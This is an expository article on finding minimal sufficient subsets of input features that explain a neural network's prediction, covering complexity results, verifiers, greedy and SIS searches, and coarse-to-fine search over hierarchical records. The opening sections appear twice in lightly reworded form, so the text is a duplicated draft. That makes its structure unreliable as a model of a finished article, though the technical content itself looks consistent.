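# Coarse-to-fine search for minimal input explanations of neural network predictions

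## Minimal explanations and why every subset cannot be checked

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, film review or customer record, and returns one label from a fixed list. A minimal input explanation is a part of that input that is enough on its own to keep the label, but would not be enough if anything were removed from it. For a 96-word review that a network labels "positive", the explanation might be four words. Each explanation covers one prediction and does not describe how the network computes it.

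Better-known explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, give each piece of the input an importance score. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, object that separate scores cannot easily capture interactions, such as two features that cancel each other out. A subset avoids this problem because all its members are tested together. The whole input is always enough to fix its own label, so offering it as an explanation is uninformative. The fewer pieces an explanation holds fixed, the more it reveals about the decision.

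An input x has n features, where a feature is the smallest piece a search can keep or drop, such as a pixel, a word or a field in a record. The network computes a score for each label, and the predicted label c(x) is the one with the highest score. A subset S of the features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep their actual values and the other features are treated according to a stated rule. Logicians and verification researchers also use the terms "abductive explanation", "sufficient reason" and "PI-explanation" (after the prime implicants of Boolean logic), but they disagree on whether these terms cover only subsets from which no feature can be dropped.

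### Three rules for the dropped features

Masking is the rule that needs the least computation. The search replaces every dropped feature with a stand-in value, such as grey for a pixel, zero for a number or the neighbouring frame for a video frame, and runs the network once. Each run is called a model query. If the predicted label stays the same, S is sufficient under masking for that stand-in.

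Under the second rule the dropped features may take any value at all. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, write the condition as a statement about every input z in the whole input space D:

∀ z ∈ D: (zᵢ = xᵢ for every i ∈ S) ⇒ c(z) = c(x)

In words: every conceivable input that agrees with x on S gets the same label as x.

The third rule keeps the "for all" and shrinks its range. Dropped features may move, but only within a distance ε of the actual input. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use this version because it is more feasible to check, and their definition comes to

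∀ z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε: (zᵢ = xᵢ for every i ∈ S) ⇒ c(z) = c(x)

If ‖·‖ is the maximum norm, the condition ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε means that no feature changes by more than ε. When features take continuous values, no finite number of model queries can settle either formula in general, except for some special kinds of network. Checking the formulas instead requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's prediction holds for every input in a stated region. One call to the verifier is a verification query, which usually takes far more computation than a model query.

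Under both "for all" rules, adding features to a sufficient subset always leaves it sufficient. This property is called monotone sufficiency, and most of the later algorithms rely on it. To see why it holds, suppose S is sufficient and T is S with a feature added. Every input that agrees with x on T also agrees with x on S, so the inputs T must cover are among those S already covers, all of which keep the label. It follows that if a subset is not sufficient, none of its subsets are either, so a search can skip them all.

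Masking offers no such guarantee. Each subset then corresponds to exactly one altered input, and the test of S need not have covered the one for T. The network may well perform poorly on a picture that is half grey and half intact even if it performs well on both the full picture and a mostly grey one.

### Minimal, 1-minimal and minimum explanations

A minimal explanation is a sufficient subset with no sufficient proper subset. A 1-minimal explanation is a sufficient subset that meets a weaker condition, that removing any single feature makes it insufficient. Neither condition guarantees a minimum explanation, which is a sufficient subset with the fewest features.

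Bassan and Katz give a three-feature network in which a minimal explanation is not the minimum one. Each feature is 0 or 1, and in the actual input all three are 1. The label stays the same whenever features 1 and 2 are both 1, and also whenever feature 3 is 1. The set {1, 2} is therefore sufficient, and it is minimal because removing either feature makes it insufficient. But {3} is also sufficient and has only one feature, so it is the minimum.

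A set can be 1-minimal without being minimal. Suppose a different network, again with three features, screens orders in a web shop, and masking sets a feature to 0. Feature 1 is 1 if the billing address is abroad, feature 2 is 1 if the delivery address is abroad, and feature 3 is 1 if the payment has cleared. The network approves an order when the payment has cleared and features 1 and 2 are equal, so it approves the order (1, 1, 1). Masking either address feature alone makes the two differ, and masking feature 3 marks the payment as not cleared. The network rejects the order in each case, so the full set {1, 2, 3} is 1-minimal. But masking both address features makes them equal again, so {3} is sufficient and the full set is not minimal.

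This cannot happen when sufficiency is monotone. Any proper subset of S lies inside S with one feature removed, so if every single removal fails, every larger removal fails too, and 1-minimal and minimal coincide. This is why Bassan and colleagues can define minimality by single removals alone. In the web shop, switching from masking to free values also changes the explanation for the same network and order from one field to three. When both addresses can take any value, they might disagree, so {3} is no longer sufficient and the only sufficient subset is the whole record.

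### Where a search can be coarse

A coarse-to-fine search starts with large pieces, then examines details only in what remains. Three quite different things can be large at the start.

The search can keep or drop whole groups of features instead of individual pixels or words. A group might be an image region, a sentence, a video frame or a branch of a record. Bassan and Katz call these groups bundles, and propose them partly because people find explanations made of bundles easier to read.

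A search can test features in large batches and still produce an explanation made up of single features. It tries to remove many features in one test and goes back to smaller groups only if that test fails.

The search can instead use a coarse model of the network, called an abstract network, which is smaller or simpler and has an output range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. Bassan and colleagues build theirs by merging neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question and bounding the error this introduces. Any subset that is sufficient for the abstract network is provably sufficient for the original. If a subset fails on the abstract network, it may still be sufficient for the original, so the search has to move on to a finer abstract network.

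### The exponential count

More elaborate methods are needed because testing every subset of features and keeping the smallest one that passes would take too long for nearly any input of interest. Each feature is either included or left out, so n features have 2ⁿ subsets. A text of 8 sentences with 12 words each has 96 words and 2⁹⁶ subsets, about 8 × 10²⁸. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to test them all. A small grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features and roughly 10²³⁶ subsets.

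Checking only small subsets doesn't help much, because the same text has about 1.1 × 10¹³ subsets of exactly ten words, and nobody knows in advance whether ten is the right number. Coarser units reduce the count drastically, since eight sentences have only 256 subsets, but searching over them also has drawbacks.

The difficulty comes from both the number of subsets and the computation needed to test each one. Testing a subset takes one run of the network under masking, but may involve an exponential number of cases under the "for all" rules.

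### What one proof costs

Proving that a subset is sufficient is sometimes easy. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a toy network with positive weights, three inputs and two labels. The input is (0, 1, 1), and the scores are 15 for the first label and 46 for the second. To test whether features 2 and 3 suffice, the verifier holds them at 1 and lets feature 1 range from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 then receives a value between 3 and 5. The verifier carries such intervals forward through the remaining neurons and finds that the first label's score lies between 15 and 22 and the second's between 46 and 55. The ranges do not overlap, so the subset is sufficient. The proof took little more work than running the network twice.

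In networks with weights of both signs, these intervals tend to be wider than the true ranges, and once they overlap they prove nothing. An exact answer then requires splitting the problem into cases. Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU nodes, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Each node therefore has two modes, and within each combination of modes the network is linear and easy to analyse. But a network with m such nodes has up to 2ᵐ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, report that plain case splitting showed this growth in practice too, and was workable only for very small networks. Their algorithm postpones the splits and can often avoid them. They used it to prove properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLU nodes each, about ten times the size that earlier methods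 could handle.

The same paper contains the basic hardness result. Given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its input and output, deciding whether some input satisfies them all is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. No one has found an algorithm for any of them that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there is none (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Katz and colleagues prove the result by encoding 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, as a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses with three true-or-false literals each, and the task is to find an assignment that makes every clause true. A single ReLU node can evaluate a clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where the q's are the literals' values, equals 1 if at least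 one of them is 1 and equals 0 if none is. The network adds up the clause values, so its output can reach the number of clauses exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the original proof and repaired both. The proof never bounds the length of the certificate, an input made of real numbers that could in principle take unlimited space to write down. There is also a fault in how the construction forces continuous inputs to behave like 0 and 1. To fix the first gap, they use a different certificate, a guess at the mode of every ReLU node. This leaves only a linear program, which known methods solve quickly. The theorem still holds, and in a stronger form, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It becomes tractable when the number of ReLU nodes has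 a fixed cap, but that helps little with networks of practical size.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input that agrees with x on S but gets a different label, is NP-complete. S is sufficient if there is no counterexample, so checking sufficiency is the complementary problem and belongs to coNP, the class of complements of NP problems. A single counterexample refutes sufficiency, but no comparably short proof of sufficiency is known in general.

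### What the minimum costs on top

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) separate the two sources of hardness by comparing types of model. They consider only features that are 0 or 1, let dropped features take either value, and ask whether a given subset is sufficient and whether any sufficient subset has at most k features.

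| Model | Is this subset sufficient? | Is there one with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (no hidden layer) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The middle row shows that the number of subsets is enough to make the problem hard. For a decision tree, checking one candidate is quick, but finding the smallest is still NP-complete. In the bottom row, there are many subsets and each one is also hard to check. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that would fall into NP if every NP question along the way could be answered instantly. Its typical form is "there is a choice such that for all replies something holds", and the minimum explanation fits that form exactly: there is a subset such that the label stays the same for all values of the remaining features. Theorists strongly believe this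 class is harder than NP. Barceló and colleagues add that their lower bounds already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth.

The perceptron in the top row needs no search over subsets because its features do not interact. For example, suppose a perceptron has the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ − 2 and answers "yes" when the score is at least 0. The input (1, 1, 0) scores 5. Flipping feature 1 lowers the score by 4, flipping feature 2 lowers it by 3, and flipping feature 3 lowers it by 2. To find out whether any single feature is enough, we only need to test feature 1, which has the largest effect. With feature 1 held fixed and the other two set to their worst values, the score is 4 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 0, which is still a "yes", so {1} is a minimum explanation.

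Some networks with hidden layers are also easier to check. A network is monotone if raising any feature never lowers the score that determines the label. (This property is unrelated to monotone sufficiency, which holds for every network under the "for all" rules.) For the label "yes", we know in advance that the worst case sets every dropped feature to its lowest permitted value. If the label stays the same there, it stays the same for all other permitted values, so one model query can replace a verification query. For the label "no", the worst case sets every dropped feature to its highest permitted value.

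A minimal explanation is easy to compute for a monotone network, but finding the smallest one is still hard in general. Suppose each feature represents a point in a graph, the actual input is all ones, and the network answers "yes" only if every line in the graph has at least one endpoint set to 1. ReLU nodes can compute this with the same trick used for the clauses above. A sufficient subset is then a set of points that touches every line, and finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

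### Settling for high probability

A subset S that must preserve the label for every value of the other features can be large. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, give the example of adversarial patches, small manipulated regions of an image that change the label. Such a patch need not cover the object, so a sufficient subset has to include large portions of the image regardless of the object's size. They therefore relax the requirement and call S δ-relevant if the label stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features take random values.

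The softer requirement does not make the exact version of the problem easier. Deciding whether a δ-relevant subset with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. The NP part comes from the many candidate subsets, and the PP part comes from checking one of them, since an exact comparison with δ amounts to counting how many of the possible completions keep the label. The proofs are for Boolean circuits, but they carry over to ReLU networks because such networks can simulate circuits of similar size.

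Sampling can check a subset if it is acceptable to answer wrongly when the subset's probability lies just below δ, within a margin γ. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, describes a procedure that draws 2 ln 3 / γ² random completions, rounded up, runs the model on each, and accepts S if the share that keeps the label is at least δ − γ/2. The answer is correct with probability at least two thirds, and repeating the procedure can bring that probability as close to 1 as needed. For a margin of 0.1, each run takes 220 model queries, whether the input is a record with ten fields or an image with a million pixels.

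Finding a small subset remains hard even with the margin in place. The journal version proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. Returning the entire input already achieves a factor of d, so in the worst case no fast method can guarantee a much better result than this trivial answer. This seems to me the most limiting of the results in practice, because it rules out a guarantee of a good approximation as well as of the exact minimum.

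## Minimal explanations and why every subset cannot be checked

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, film review or customer record, and returns one label from a fixed list. A minimal input explanation is a part of the input that is enough on its own to keep the label, but would no longer be enough if anything were removed from it. For a 96-word review that a network labels "positive", the explanation might be four words. Each explanation covers a single prediction and does not describe how the network computes it.

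The better-known explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, give each piece of the input an importance score. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) object in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* that separate scores cannot easily capture interactions, such as two features that cancel each other out. A subset avoids this problem because its members are tested together. The whole input is always enough to fix its own label, so using it as the explanation is uninformative. The fewer pieces an explanation holds fixed, the more it reveals about the decision.

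An input x has n features, where a feature is the smallest piece a search can keep or drop, such as a pixel, a word, or a field in a record. The network computes a score for each label, and the predicted label c(x) is the one with the highest score. A subset S of the features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep their actual values and the other features follow a stated rule. Logicians and verification researchers also call such a subset an "abductive explanation", "sufficient reason" or "PI-explanation" (after the prime implicants of Boolean logic), but they disagree on whether these terms also require that no more features can be removed.

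### Three rules for the dropped features

Masking is the rule that takes the least computation. The search replaces every dropped feature with a stand-in value, such as grey for a pixel, zero for a number or a neighbouring frame for a frame of video, and then runs the network once (one model query). If the label stays the same, S is sufficient under masking with that stand-in.

Under the second rule the dropped features may take any value at all. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, write the condition as a statement about every input z in the whole input space D:

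∀ z ∈ D: (zᵢ = xᵢ for every i ∈ S) ⇒ c(z) = c(x)

In words: every conceivable input that agrees with x on S gets the same label as x.

The third rule keeps the "for all" and shrinks its range. Dropped features may move, but only within a distance ε of the actual input. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use this version because it is more feasible to check, and their definition comes to

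∀ z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε: (zᵢ = xᵢ for every i ∈ S) ⇒ c(z) = c(x)

If ‖·‖ is the maximum norm, ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε means that no feature changes by more than ε. When features take continuous values, no finite number of model queries can settle either formula in general. Checking them therefore takes a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's prediction holds for every input in a stated region. Each call to the verifier is a verification query, which usually takes far more computation than a model query.

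Many of the search algorithms rely on a property that the two "for all" rules share, called monotone sufficiency: adding features to a sufficient subset always leaves it sufficient. If T is a sufficient subset S plus one more feature, then every input that agrees with x on T also agrees with x on S. The inputs that T has to cover are therefore among those that S already covers, all of which keep the label. It follows that if a subset is not sufficient, none of its subsets are either, so a search can skip them all.

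Masking does not guarantee this, because each subset corresponds to exactly one altered input, and the test of S may not have covered the input for T. A network may well label the full picture and a mostly grey one correctly but mislabel one that is half grey.

### Minimal, 1-minimal and minimum explanations

A 1-minimal explanation is a sufficient subset that stops being sufficient if it loses any single feature. A minimal explanation meets the stronger condition that none of its proper subsets is sufficient. A minimum explanation is a sufficient subset with the fewest features, and both minimal and 1-minimal explanations can be larger than that.

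Bassan and Katz illustrate the difference between a minimal and a minimum explanation with a three-feature network. Each feature is 0 or 1, and in the actual input all three are 1. The predicted label stays the same whenever features 1 and 2 are both 1, and also whenever feature 3 is 1. The subset {1, 2} is therefore sufficient, and it is minimal because removing either feature makes it insufficient. But {3} is also sufficient, and it is the minimum because it has only one feature.

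A set can be 1-minimal without being minimal. Suppose a different network, again with three features, screens orders in a web shop, and we test sufficiency by masking, which sets a feature to 0. Feature 1 is 1 if the billing address is abroad, feature 2 is 1 if the delivery address is abroad, and feature 3 is 1 if the payment has cleared. The network approves an order when the payment has cleared and the two addresses agree, so it approves the actual order, (1, 1, 1). Masking either address alone makes the addresses disagree, and the network rejects the order. Masking the payment also leads to rejection, so the full set {1, 2, 3} is 1-minimal. But it is not minimal, because masking both addresses at once makes them agree again. The network then approves the order, so {3} is sufficient.

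This cannot happen when sufficiency is monotone. Any proper subset of S lies inside S minus some single feature, so if every single removal fails, every larger removal fails too, and 1-minimal and minimal coincide. This is why Bassan and colleagues can define minimality by single removals alone. In the web shop, switching from masking to free values also changes the explanation for the same network and order from one field to three. When both addresses can take any value, they might disagree, so {3} is no longer sufficient and the only sufficient subset is the whole record.

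### Where a search can be coarse

A coarse-to-fine search starts with large pieces, then examines in detail only what remains. Three quite different things can be large at the start.

The search can keep or drop coarse units instead of individual pixels or words. Each unit is a group of features that are kept or dropped together, such as an image region, a sentence, a video frame or a branch of a record. Bassan and Katz call these units bundles and propose them partly because people find explanations made of bundles easier to read.

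A search can test features in coarse batches and still return an explanation made of single features. It tries to remove many features at once and turns to smaller groups only if that test fails.

The search can also be coarse in how it models the network. An abstract network is a smaller or simplified version of the original whose output range always contains the original's output. Bassan and colleagues build theirs by merging neurons that behave alike on the inputs being considered, then bounding the error this introduces. Any subset that is sufficient for the abstract network is provably sufficient for the original. A subset that fails on the abstract network may still be sufficient for the original, so the search has to move on to a finer abstract network.

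### The exponential count

These methods are needed because testing every subset and keeping the smallest one that passes is infeasible for nearly any input of interest. Each feature is either in a subset or out of it, so n features have 2ⁿ subsets. A text of 8 sentences with 12 words each has 96 words and 2⁹⁶ subsets, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to test them all. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features and roughly 10²³⁶ subsets.

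Checking only small subsets doesn't help much. The same text has about 1.1 × 10¹³ subsets of exactly ten words, and nobody knows in advance whether ten is the right number. Using coarser units, such as sentences instead of words, reduces the count, since eight sentences have only 256 subsets.

Checking every subset is difficult because there are so many and because testing even one can require a lot of computation. Masking takes one run of the network per subset, but the "for all" rules may require checking an exponential number of cases for a single subset.

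### What one proof costs

It is sometimes easy to prove that a subset of features is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a toy network with positive weights, three inputs and two labels. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network scores the first label 15 and the second 46. To test whether features 2 and 3 suffice, the verifier holds them at 1 and lets feature 1 range from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 then receives a value between 3 and 5. The verifier carries such intervals through the remaining neurons and finds that the first label's score lies between 15 and 22 and the second's between 46 and 55. The second label always scores higher, so the subset is sufficient. The proof takes little more work than running the network twice.

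In networks with weights of both signs, these intervals tend to be wider than the true ranges, and once they overlap they prove nothing. An exact answer then requires splitting the problem into cases. Most of the theory concerns networks of ReLU nodes, which pass a positive value on unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Each node therefore has two modes, and within each combination of modes the network is linear and easy to analyse. But a network with m ReLU nodes has up to 2ᵐ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that plain case splitting showed this growth in practice too, and was workable only for very small networks. Their algorithm postpones the splits and can often avoid them. They used it to prove properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, about ten times the size that earlier methods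 could handle. Verifiers have improved quickly since then, but Bassan and colleagues still described scale as a major challenge in 2025.

*Reluplex* also proves that, given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its input and output, deciding whether some input satisfies them all is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. No one has found an algorithm for any of them that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there is none (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Katz and colleagues encode a well-known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false statements, and the solver has to find an assignment that makes at least one statement in every clause true. If each q is 1 when its statement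 is true and 0 when it is false, a single ReLU node can evaluate a clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, so its output can reach the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The original proof had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) identify and repair in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. First, the proof never bounds the length of the certificate, an input made of real numbers that could in principle take unlimited space to write down. They instead use a guess at the mode of every ReLU node as the certificate, which leaves only a linear program that known methods solve quickly. Second, there was a fault in the way the construction forces continuous inputs to behave like 0 and 1. The theorem still holds, and in a stronger form, because the problem is NP-hard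 even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed cap, but this helps little with networks of practical size.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input that agrees with x on S but gets a different label, is NP-complete. S is sufficient if there is no counterexample, so checking sufficiency is the complement of that problem and belongs to the class coNP. A single counterexample shows that S is not sufficient, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that S is sufficient in general.

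### What the minimum costs on top

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare several types of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, which makes it possible to tell the two sources of hardness apart. They consider only features that are 0 or 1, let dropped features take either value, and ask whether a given subset is sufficient and whether there is any sufficient subset with at most k features.

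| Model | Is this subset sufficient? | Is there one with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (no hidden layer) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a decision tree, checking one candidate subset is quick, but finding the smallest explanation is still NP-complete because there are so many subsets. For a ReLU network, checking a candidate is hard too. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that would be in NP if every NP question along the way could be answered instantly. Its typical form is "there is a choice such that for all replies something holds", and the minimum explanation problem has this form: there is a subset such that for all values of the remaining features the label stays the same. Theorists strongly believe this class is harder than NP. Barceló and colleagues add that their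 lower bounds already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so the difficulty doesn't depend on great depth.

Finding a minimum explanation for a perceptron does not require a search over subsets, because its features do not interact. For example, suppose a perceptron computes the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ − 2 and answers "yes" when the score is 0 or above. The input (1, 1, 0) scores 5. Flipping feature 1 lowers the score by 4, feature 2 by 3, and feature 3 by 2. To find out whether any single feature is enough, only the one with the largest fall needs to be tested. With feature 1 held fixed and the other two set to their worst values, the score is 4 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 0, which is still a "yes", so {1} is a minimum explanation.

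Some networks with hidden layers share part of this advantage. A network is monotone if raising any feature never lowers the score that determines the label. This is a property of the network, whereas monotone sufficiency holds for every network under the "for all" rules. For the label "yes", the worst case is known in advance: every dropped feature takes its lowest permitted value, whether the features are free or may each move by ε. If the label stays "yes" there, it stays "yes" for all permitted values, so one model query can replace a verification query, and finding a minimal explanation takes little computation.

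Finding a minimum sufficient subset is hard in general, even for a monotone network. Suppose each feature represents a point in a graph, the actual input is all ones, and the network outputs "yes" only if every line in the graph has at least one endpoint set to 1. ReLU nodes can compute this in the same way as the clauses above, and the resulting network is monotone. A sufficient subset is then a set of points that touches every line, and finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

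### Settling for high probability

A subset S that must preserve the label for every value of the other features can be large. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, give the example of adversarial patches, small manipulated regions of an image that change the label. A sufficient subset has to cover large portions of the image to rule these out, whatever the size of the object. They therefore relax the requirement by giving the other features random values and calling S δ-relevant if the label stays the same with probability at least δ.

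The softer requirement does not make the exact problem easier. Deciding whether a δ-relevant subset with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. The NP part comes from the many candidate subsets. The PP part comes from checking one of them, since an exact comparison with δ amounts to counting how many of the possible completions keep the label. The proofs concern Boolean circuits, and they carry over to ReLU networks because such networks can simulate circuits of similar size.

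Sampling can check a subset S if a wrong answer is acceptable for subsets whose probability lies just below δ, within a margin γ. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, gives a procedure that draws 2 ln 3 / γ² random completions, rounded up, runs the model on each, and accepts S if the share that keeps the label is at least δ − γ/2. The result is correct with probability at least two thirds, and repeating the procedure can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired. One run with a margin of 0.1 takes 220 model queries, whether the input is a record with ten fields or an image with a million pixels.

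Even with the margin in place, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features, for any α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP. Returning the entire input already achieves a factor of d, so in the worst case no fast method can guarantee a much better result. This is probably the most limiting of the results in practice, because it rules out a guaranteed good approximation as well as the exact minimum.

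The search also can't rely on monotone sufficiency when the free features take random values, because fixing another feature can make the original prediction less likely. For example, suppose a network with two binary features answers "yes" except when feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0, and the actual input is (1, 1). With nothing held fixed, three of the four possible inputs give "yes", a probability of 0.75. Holding feature 1 at its actual value lowers the probability to 0.5. For decision trees, *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proposes a looser definition under which a subset-minimal result can be found in polynomial time.

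Uniform draws produce many inputs that would never occur, so Wang and colleagues draw values for the dropped features from a model of the data. The exact probability is still hard to compute, even for very simple models of data and classifier. They therefore maximise the classifier's average output, which is tractable for several kinds of model and gives a lower bound on the probability.

### Two searches over single features

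A search can still be useful despite the worst-case theorems, but it should probably aim for a subset that is minimal, or at least 1-minimal, instead of the minimum. Coarse-to-fine methods try to improve on two such searches, both of which handle features one at a time.

Greedy deletion starts from the full input and tries to drop each feature in turn. If the remaining features are still sufficient, the feature is removed permanently; otherwise it stays. An input with n features takes n checks. Bassan and Katz credit the framework to Ignatiev and colleagues, who published it in 2019, and use a verifier to run each check as one query. Under the "for all" rules, a single pass gives a minimal result because sufficiency is monotone, so a feature that was indispensable in a larger subset remains indispensable after further removals. This does not hold with masking. A feature that had to stay at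 first may become removable once others have gone, as with the two addresses in the web shop, so even 1-minimality requires repeated passes until one removes nothing.

The order in which a search tries to drop features determines which minimal explanation it finds. In the network where {1, 2} and {3} are both minimal, a search that tries to drop feature 3 first ends with {1, 2}, while one that starts with feature 1 ends with {3}. Bassan and Katz therefore rank the features with a quick heuristic and try to drop the least important ones first. They can also bound how far the result is from the minimum. If altering some set of features can change the label, every sufficient subset must contain at least one member of that set. A feature that can change the label by itself therefore belongs to every explanation, and such features are comparatively quick to find because the query holds all the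 others fixed. These features, together with pairs that can jointly change the label, give a lower bound on the size of any explanation. If the greedy result has seven features and the lower bound is five, the result is at most 7/5 times the minimum size.

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a full pass at one minute per verification query would still take about 35 days. The queries also get slower during the pass, because each dropped feature enlarges the region that the verifier has to cover.

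The other search, backward selection, uses only masking and model queries. It is the core of sufficient input subsets (SIS), which Carter and colleagues published in 2019. The user sets a threshold for the label's score. The search masks each feature on its own, records the score, and then permanently masks the feature whose masking lowers the score least. It repeats this with the remaining features until all are masked. This ranks the features, with those masked last at the top. Starting from the fully masked input, the search then restores features from the top of the ranking down until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features are the explanation.

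Unlike one greedy pass with masking, the many comparisons guarantee a 1-minimal result, meaning that removing any single feature makes the score too low. Suppose the search stops after restoring k features. The score was still too low with k − 1 of them, and the backward phase had chosen those k − 1 by comparing all k possible removals and picking the least harmful. Every other single removal would therefore have left the score at least as low. The guarantee requires no assumption about the network. However, a smaller sufficient subset may still exist, and "sufficient" means only that the score is high enough with one particular stand-in for the missing features.

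The number of model queries grows quadratically with the input size n. The first round takes n queries, the second n − 1, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. That is 4,656 queries for the text of 96 words, which is manageable, but about 1.26 billion for the image of 224 by 224 pixels.

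## Removing whole parts first by querying the model

Greedy deletion needs at least one model query per feature. A search that first tries to drop whole sentences or whole branches of a record can rule out dozens or thousands of features with one query.

This approach is used mostly in software engineering and computer security, for practical reasons. The search needs only the network's outputs. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) stress in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* that it therefore works on proprietary models, and that programmers can use it without knowing the network's architecture. Many inputs also already have parts that can serve as coarse units, such as sentences in text, functions and statements in programs, and branches in JSON, a common text format for nested data. Pevný, Lisý and colleagues (2022) observe in *Explaining Classifiers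 Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* that fields in the same branch tend to belong together. In their records of devices on a network, one branch lists the open ports and another holds what the device announces about itself. Some of their inputs are also far too large for a search like SIS, whose number of queries grows quadratically. The largest malware reports in their collection contain over fifty million nodes.

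### When a coarse start saves queries

For a text of 8 sentences with 12 words each, one pass of greedy deletion over single words takes 96 queries. A two-stage search first tries to drop each sentence, which takes 8 queries, and then tries to drop each word in the sentences that remain. If 2 sentences remain, the second stage takes 24 queries and the total is 32. If all 8 remain, the second stage takes 96 queries and the total rises to 104.

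In general, suppose the input has g groups of m features and k groups survive the first stage. Two stages take g + km queries and single features take gm, so the coarse start pays off when

g + km < gm

This is the same as (g − k)m > g. Each dropped group saves m queries, and the total saving has to exceed the g queries that the first stage uses. With 12-word sentences as groups, dropping one sentence is enough, since the search then takes 8 + 84 = 92 queries instead of 96. With word pairs, there are 48 groups, and the search has to drop more than half of them to save any queries.

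Very large groups have the opposite drawback, because each surviving group leaves many features to test in the second stage. If k groups survive regardless of the group size m, searching an input of n features takes n/m + km queries, which is smallest at m = √(n/k). For a log of 10,000 lines with four surviving groups, the best group size is 50 lines, and the search takes 200 + 200 = 400 queries. The formula is only a rough guide, because nobody knows k in advance and k changes with the group size.

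Further levels save even more queries. Suppose a record is five levels deep and every node has ten children, which gives 100,000 leaves. If one node survives at each level, the search takes 5 × 10 = 50 queries. If three survive at each level, it takes 10 + 4 × 30 = 130 queries.

The number of queries depends on how the evidence is spread across sentences. If four words make a review positive, the two stages take 8 + 12 = 20 queries when the words are all in one sentence and 8 + 48 = 56 when they are in four different sentences. The first stage can also drop a sentence that contained a smaller explanation, and the second stage does not restore it.

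Masking may require repeated passes, but these take few queries once whole parts have been removed. When only four words remain, for example, it takes four more queries to confirm that none of them can be removed.

### Level by level through a record

Pevný and colleagues extend the two stages to as many levels as a JSON record has. Their networks follow the record's structure, turning each branch into a fixed-length vector, combining the vectors of neighbouring branches, and passing the result up to the root. Real records often lack some branches, so training also produces a stand-in for each kind of branch that may be absent. The network can therefore handle a record with a branch removed, which is probably a less artificial input than a photograph with part of it greyed out.

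The search runs as follows:

1. Rank all branches by importance. One ranking uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the network's output reacts to small changes in the numbers for a branch. Another uses Banzhaf values, a measure from game theory. It runs the network on many random parts of the record and subtracts the average output without a branch from the average output with it.
2. Among the children of the root, choose a small sufficient set. Add children from the top of the ranking until the network is confident enough, then try to drop them again in random order, and repeat until none can go. Each child counts as present or absent together with all its descendants.
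3. Go down one level. The candidates are now the children of the nodes that survived. Choose a small sufficient set among them in the same way, and continue until the leaves.

A greedy variant of the second step needs no ranking. It tries every candidate and adds the one that raises the network's confidence most.

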